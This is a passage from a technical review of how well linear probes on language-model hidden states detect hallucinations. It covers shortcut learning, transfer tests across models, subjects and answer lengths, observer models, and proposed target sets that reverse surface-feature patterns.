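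Answer-anchored cases also involved less popular subjects, and the models answered them less accurately. A probe may therefore rely on how an answer looks mainly when the model has little information about the subject. This would be hard to avoid if the hidden state contained no better evidence, but it would also cause false alarms on rare but correct names, making the probe unfair to obscure subjects.

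A similar test would work on long answers, and it is the closest equivalent of the grey image for a model that writes from memory. Researchers could replace Edith Marlow, in both the prompt and the biography, with an equally obscure botanist whose name has the same number of tokens. Almost every true statement would become false, while the scored names and dates stayed the same. If the scores of the formerly true spans did not rise, they would not depend on whether the spans were true of the subject. The unexpected-word problem remains, so the test also needs a control that replaces something irrelevant.

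### When the language model has learned the shortcut

A probe can fail a swap test even if it has learned no shortcut, because the language model may represent the true and false versions in the same way. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created this situation on purpose. They invented 20,000 people, each with a first, middle and last name and six attributes, including a birthplace. A parameter ρ sets the probability that the surname determines an attribute, which is otherwise random.

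The team trained small language models on texts about 10,000 of these people and repeated this for different values of ρ. For the test, they invented a counterpart for each of 2,000 people from the training data by changing only the middle name. They then asked the models where each person and each counterpart was born. They counted any answer about a counterpart as a hallucination because the training texts didn't include that person.

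AUROC fell as ρ rose for the detectors tested, which included perplexity, entropy and a linear probe on hidden states, and most performed badly at ρ = 0.9. The same happened when the team taught the invented facts to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters. In another experiment, the team linked the wording of a question to the attribute it asked about, and most detectors again got worse as the link became stronger.

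The probe likely failed because the language model stopped distinguishing individuals. At ρ = 0.9, a model that uses only the surname gets at least 90% of birthplaces right, so memorizing each person adds little accuracy. Such a model gives the same confident answer for a real person and an invented one with the same surname, and its hidden states for the two may barely differ. The probe cannot have failed by using surnames to predict the labels. Each real person shares a surname with an invented counterpart, so a detector based on surnames alone would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 at every value of ρ.

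Wang and colleagues also prove a result of this kind for kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts from similarity to the training examples. In their setting, the label is almost fixed in some regions of the input space and random in others. With enough data, a model that generalises well becomes confident throughout the predictable regions, even on examples outside its training data. No confidence threshold can then separate training examples from new ones in those regions. The proof covers detectors based on confidence but does not cover trained probes.

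The evidence from real models is weaker. The team had GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B answer questions from SimpleQA and grouped the answers by how often the people and things in the question and answer appear together in Wikipedia articles. Detection got worse as this overlap increased, and most detectors, including linear probes, barely beat chance in the group with the most overlap.

In one example, a model was asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The wrong answer overlaps with "computer scientist" about eight times as much as the right one. But nobody varied the overlap in these questions, and the groups may also differ in subject or difficulty.

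A probe may miss the false "David Wilson" because it has learned that common names are usually correct, or because the language model associates the name so strongly with botany that it processes the error like a known fact. Balancing the probe's training data can help with the first shortcut, since the hidden state may still contain evidence of the error that the probe doesn't use. It may not help with the second, because the hidden state may not contain that evidence.

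Researchers can tell these apart by training a new probe on true and false names of equal frequency, trying several layers, and testing it on other subjects. If the new probe catches errors like "David Wilson", the old one failed to use available evidence. If it also fails, either the hidden states lack the evidence or a linear probe can't extract it, and checking the name against an outside source is probably better.

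## Testing the probe on other models and subjects

A transfer test runs a trained probe, without retraining it, on answers from another language model, on another subject or of a different length. If its AUROC drops sharply, the probe has learned something specific to its training data. A probe that keeps its AUROC has learned something more general, but that could still be a surface feature such as token rarity, since many models make more mistakes on obscure subjects.

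### What a change of model can show

A probe attached to one model can score another model's answer if the first model reads the answer and computes its own hidden states for it. Suppose a Llama model wrote that Edith Marlow's monograph appeared in 1974, and a Mistral model with its own probe reads the sentence. How well the Mistral probe should do depends on what it uses:

| What the probe uses | Expected result on another model's answers |
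|---|---|
| Traces of how its own model produced an answer, such as a failed attempt to recall the year | Lower accuracy, because its model did not write the answer |
| Its model's stored knowledge | Similar accuracy on facts its model knows, low accuracy on others |
| Position, rarity, length or word type | Similar accuracy wherever errors follow the same pattern |

A large loss would be evidence against the probe relying on surface features, but a small loss is consistent with it relying on either surface features or stored knowledge. A small loss is also consistent with the probe detecting traces of failed recall, because models tend to fail on the same facts. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states at the end of a question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. Another model's hidden states worked about as well as the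 answering model's own. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a sign that one model could not recall the answer also predicted that the other would fail.

The team then tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. For the three smaller models, the answering model's own hidden states now had an advantage of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC on factual questions, averaged over layers, and none on mathematics. A model's hidden states therefore seem to contain a little private information about its factual errors.

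Other papers differ on how well error detection transfers between models. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes a predictor, trained on many models' answers, that was no worse at judging other models' answers than its own. *HACK* (2025) reports that a probe detected a model's hallucinations less well when it was trained on data not specific to that model.

Ashuach and colleagues also reduced the questions to their names and nouns, and the probes kept a substantial part of their performance on factual questions. Familiarity with the subject, which is closely related to rarity, may explain much of why one model's hidden states predict another's errors.

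### Other models' long answers

Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for each of five models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and tested every probe on every model's answers. They used the variant with extra weight matrices, not the plain linear probe. A probe's AUROC on another model's answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model result. A probe for Mistral-Small-24B also did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as when trained on Mistral's own, with differences of at most 0.02.

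The team concludes that the probes mostly capture "model-agnostic features of factuality". The results are evidence against the probes relying mainly on traces of recall specific to their own model. But all five models answered the same 2,000 test prompts, and the same procedure labelled their answers. A subject that is obscure to one model is usually obscure to the others, and any labelling bias against rare names would affect the labels for all five. So a probe that used surface features should also transfer well.

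Itkin's feature-based detector for RAGTruth does not use the writing model's hidden states. When Itkin left one of the six writing models out of training and tested on that model's answers, the average AUROC was 0.808, compared with 0.840 when the training data included all six. A drop of only 0.03 in AUROC on a new model is therefore not evidence that a detector reads the model's knowledge.

The linear probe with the AUROC of 0.87 was trained on a mixture of about 25,000 answers by all five models, only about 9,000 of them by Llama-3.3-70B. Training on this mixture favours features that predict errors in all the models' answers, including surface features the answers share.

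Researchers could test whether the Mistral probe uses stored knowledge or only surface features by asking Mistral about each fact in Llama's answers on its own. They could then compare the probe's AUROC on the facts Mistral gets right with its AUROC on the facts Mistral gets wrong. The two groups would need to match in rarity and position, because models answer questions about common facts more accurately. The AUROC should be much higher on the facts Mistral gets right if the probe uses stored knowledge, and about the same on both groups if it uses only surface features.

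### Larger models as detectors

In the same experiment, probes on larger models did better on every model's answers. This fits the idea that the probes use the model's stored knowledge, since a larger model knows more facts. Surface features would explain the improvement less well, because even a small model's hidden states can probably represent position and word frequency accurately.

But Obeso and colleagues point out that the larger models also had larger probes. For a weight matrix with a rows and b columns, the extra matrices contain r(a + b) trainable values, where the setting r was the same for all models. Llama-3.3-70B has 2.5 times as many layers as Llama-3.1-8B, and they are about twice as wide, so its probe has about five times as many trainable values.

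In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) reduce this problem by inserting a few trainable vectors into the input of an otherwise unchanged model and training a linear probe together with them. The hidden states of Qwen3-32B are a quarter wider than those of Qwen3-8B, so with the same number of vectors, the larger model's detector has only a quarter more trainable values.

On TriviaQA, each detector generally did best on its own model's answers. For any given model's answers, though, the best detector was typically the one on Qwen3-32B, which supports the stored-knowledge explanation. Plain linear probes did not improve with model size. On their own models' answers, they scored 0.766 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 0.762 for the 8-billion and 0.755 for the 32-billion. These scores are weak evidence against an effect of size because they come from different sets of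 answers.

All of Obeso and colleagues' probes did better on answers from smaller models. They suggest that larger models state correct facts that a smaller model lacks the knowledge to verify. Alternatively, smaller models' errors may follow surface features more closely. Itkin's detector scored lowest on GPT-4 (0.781), which Itkin attributes to GPT-4's lower error rate and different kinds of error. The detector scored highest on Llama-2-70B (0.829), so a model's size alone doesn't determine how hard its errors are to detect.

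### New subjects and answer lengths

Obeso and colleagues also tested their probes on HealthBench, a set of medical prompts, and on MATH, a set of math problems. The table shows the AUROC of the linear probes and of token entropy.

| Test set | Probe, Llama 8B | Probe, Llama 70B | Entropy, Llama 8B | Entropy, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.742 | 0.712 |
| HealthBench | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.665 | 0.647 |
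| MATH | 0.845 | 0.864 | 0.782 | 0.689 |

On the medical answers, token entropy's score fell by 0.07 to 0.08, while the probes' scores did not fall. The probes must therefore use something other than the model's uncertainty about the next token. This could be a factuality signal or surface features.

The medical prompts were new to the probes, but the training prompts also covered medical topics. The same procedure labelled the answers, so a bias against obscure claims would again help a probe that uses rarity. Training a surface-only detector on LongFact and testing it on HealthBench would be more informative. If the detector's score fell to about 0.5 while the probe's stayed at 0.87, the medical result would be strong evidence that the probe detects more than surface regularities.

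The mathematics result is harder to explain by rarity or word type, because the solutions have no labelled names or dates. Length could still explain it, because taking the highest token score tends to give longer solutions higher scores, and harder problems probably have both longer solutions and more errors.

But length would have to predict errors very well to account for the whole result. If the lengths of right and wrong solutions were normally distributed with equal spread, wrong solutions would have to be about 1.55 standard deviations longer on average for length alone to reach an AUROC of 0.864. Anyone with the solutions could check whether it does by computing the AUROC of length alone.

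Probes transfer better from long answers to short ones than from short to long. For Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes trained only on LongFact came within 0.05 of probes trained on TriviaQA when both were tested on TriviaQA. When tested on LongFact, probes trained on TriviaQA stayed about 0.10 below those trained on LongFact, however many short answers they were trained on.

The first result is some of the best evidence against heavy reliance on position. Answers to trivia questions are brief, so their position in the output hardly varies and can't help much in ranking them. But the team had removed borderline questions, which made the rest easy to classify. Token entropy alone reached 0.938 on the remaining questions for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.918 for the main linear probe. A probe could still use position on long answers and uncertainty on short ones.

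Surface features may also explain some of the 0.10 gap on long answers, because a probe can't learn how errors vary with position from answers that contain a single fact. They probably don't explain all of it. Suppose a probe trained on short answers uses no surface features and has an AUROC of 0.75 on LongFact. Position, rarity, type and length together have an AUROC of roughly 0.70. If they are independent of the probe's score, adding them would raise its AUROC to about 0.80, which closes half of the gap to 0.85. The rest could come from how long text changes the hidden states, or from surface features being more predictive than estimated here.

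*From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that probes trained on short questions performed reasonably well on longer texts about a single entity, but cautioned that the result may not hold for other open-ended writing.

Probes trained on narrower data have transferred much less well. Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and multiple-choice medical questions) and tested them on the third, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.57. The datasets' answers differ in form, so the probes may have learned features specific to each form.

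*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) took detectors trained on questions about scientists and tested them on 849 answers about other kinds of entities. A linear probe modelled on Aiersilan's reached 0.677 and SAPLMA reached 0.606, while scores based on perturbing the model reached 0.92 to 0.93 on the same answers. True and false answers could therefore be clearly distinguished, but the probes missed most of the difference. Obeso and colleagues trained on broad data, which is a likely reason their probes transferred better, but broad data would also help a probe learn surface regularities that hold across subjects.

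### Observers that did not write the answers

If a detector never has access to the hidden states of the model that wrote an answer, it cannot rely on information found only there. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on models that only read a source and a continuation. A probe trained on summaries of one news collection kept nearly all its accuracy on another, while a detector based on word overlap with the source fell from 0.78 to 0.42 in F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

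This may not show that the probe had learned more than surface features, because GPT-4.1 models wrote the true and false sentences in both collections using the same pair of prompts. Any difference in style between true and false sentences would transfer too. The team also applied the probe to a million passages of ordinary text, and the lowest scores consistently fell on repeated phrases. Adding the probe's direction to a model's hidden states while it wrote summaries reduced repetition and increased hallucination, and subtracting it did the reverse. The direction therefore seems to partly represent whether text is new or repeated.

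Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, avoided the problem of planted errors by using RAGTruth, in which people had marked the unsupported parts of real answers. They gave an observer model the source, the question and the finished answer, then averaged its hidden states at a layer near the middle over all tokens of the answer. They trained a logistic regression on these averages. With 15,090 training answers, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on 2,700 test answers, depending on the observer.

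Several controls narrow down what these probes use:

- **The writing model:** Leaving one of the six writing models out of training, together with all the prompts used to test it, changed the AUROC by only −0.003 on average. The probe therefore doesn't need examples of a particular model's style.
- **Length:** Answer length alone reached 0.664. When the team compared only answers in the same tenth of the length range, the best probe fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its performance.
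- **The prompt:** A probe on the last token before the answer scored only about 0.52 in cross-validation, which suggests that the difficulty of the question or source contributes little.

The prompt control is less conclusive than it seems. Error rates range from 18% to 64% across the test set's three tasks, so a detector that recognised only the task would have an AUROC of about 0.73. The task should be easy to recognise from the last token before the answer, so the control may have used a sample with a different mix of tasks.

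Differences between the writing models inflate the pooled result in a similar way. Their error rates range from 9% to 56%, so a probe that only recognised which model wrote the text would have an AUROC of about 0.72. The best probe averaged 0.857 within single writing models and 0.859 within single tasks. Rathmayr and colleagues report these averages and warn that pooling inflates their results, but they do not hold task and writing model fixed at the same time.

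They also asked the observers directly whether an answer contained anything unsupported. These verdicts had an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73, so the probe detected unsupported content from the hidden states far better than the observers did when asked. However, the comparison favours the probe because it was trained on thousands of labelled answers and could have learned any surface regularities in them, while the observers had no training for the question.

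None of the controls holds word frequency or entity type fixed. The task also differs from detecting errors in a biography written from memory, because the observer can compare the answer with the source. The study shows that an observer's hidden states can reveal whether a source supports an answer, but it doesn't show that, without a source, they reveal whether Eulalia Quispehuamán was Edith Marlow's colleague.

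On HaluEval, the probes kept an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering but fell to 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries, even though RAGTruth also contains summaries. The high question-answering scores don't by themselves show that the probes detect hallucinations, because HaluEval's true and false answers can differ in wording and length.

### A target set that breaks the pattern

A decisive transfer test would change both the model or subject and the way errors correlate with surface features. To test position, researchers could choose people outside the probe's training data and ask for the same facts about each person in two orders, with the best-known facts first or last. When the best-known facts come last, errors should be more common near the start. Chen and colleagues reversed the position pattern in captions by asking for the smallest objects first.

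To test for reliance on rarity, the questions should have unusual names as correct answers and common names as the model's typical mistakes. To test for reliance on word type, a prompt could ask for famous dates and little-known places, so that the model gets dates right more often than places.

Before scoring the new answers with the probe, researchers should score them with a detector that uses only surface features. This detector should be trained on the same answers as the probe and not refitted to the new ones. Its AUROC should be near 0.5 if surface features are unrelated to errors in the new answers, and well below 0.5 if the relationship is reversed. Without this check, researchers could miss that a set reversing the link between position and errors still preserves the link between rarity and errors.

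Suppose the probe optimally combines surface features with independent evidence about the fact, both normally distributed. With z as defined for the combined detector earlier, its result on the new set is

z(target) = [z(evidence)² + k × z(surface)²] / √[z(evidence)² + z(surface)²],

where k is 1 if the surface pattern is unchanged, 0 if it is absent and −1 if it is fully reversed. The table applies this to probes that all have an AUROC of 0.87 on ordinary answers.

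| What the probe uses | Same pattern | Pattern absent | Pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the fact only | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Evidence and surface features worth 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Evidence and surface features worth 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Surface features only | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

A probe could also do worse because the new subjects are harder. Comparing the two orders of the same facts largely removes this problem, since the subjects are identical and only the pattern differs. With 200 false and 800 true spans in each order, the difference between two AUROCs near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.025, which is small enough to detect a fall from 0.87 to 0.74. The true standard error would be larger, because facts about the same person are not independent.

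Reversing rarity is harder because a language model may process a familiar error like a known fact. Wang and colleagues found that models repeated their answers to SimpleQA questions more consistently when the people and things in the question and answer often appear together. A probe could fail on familiar errors even if it does not rely on rarity.

Training a second probe on part of the new set and testing it on other subjects in that set can again show whether the hidden states contain evidence that the original probe did not use. People should check the labels of rare names by hand, because if correct rare names are too often labelled as hallucinations, rarity would again partly predict the label, which the test is meant to prevent.
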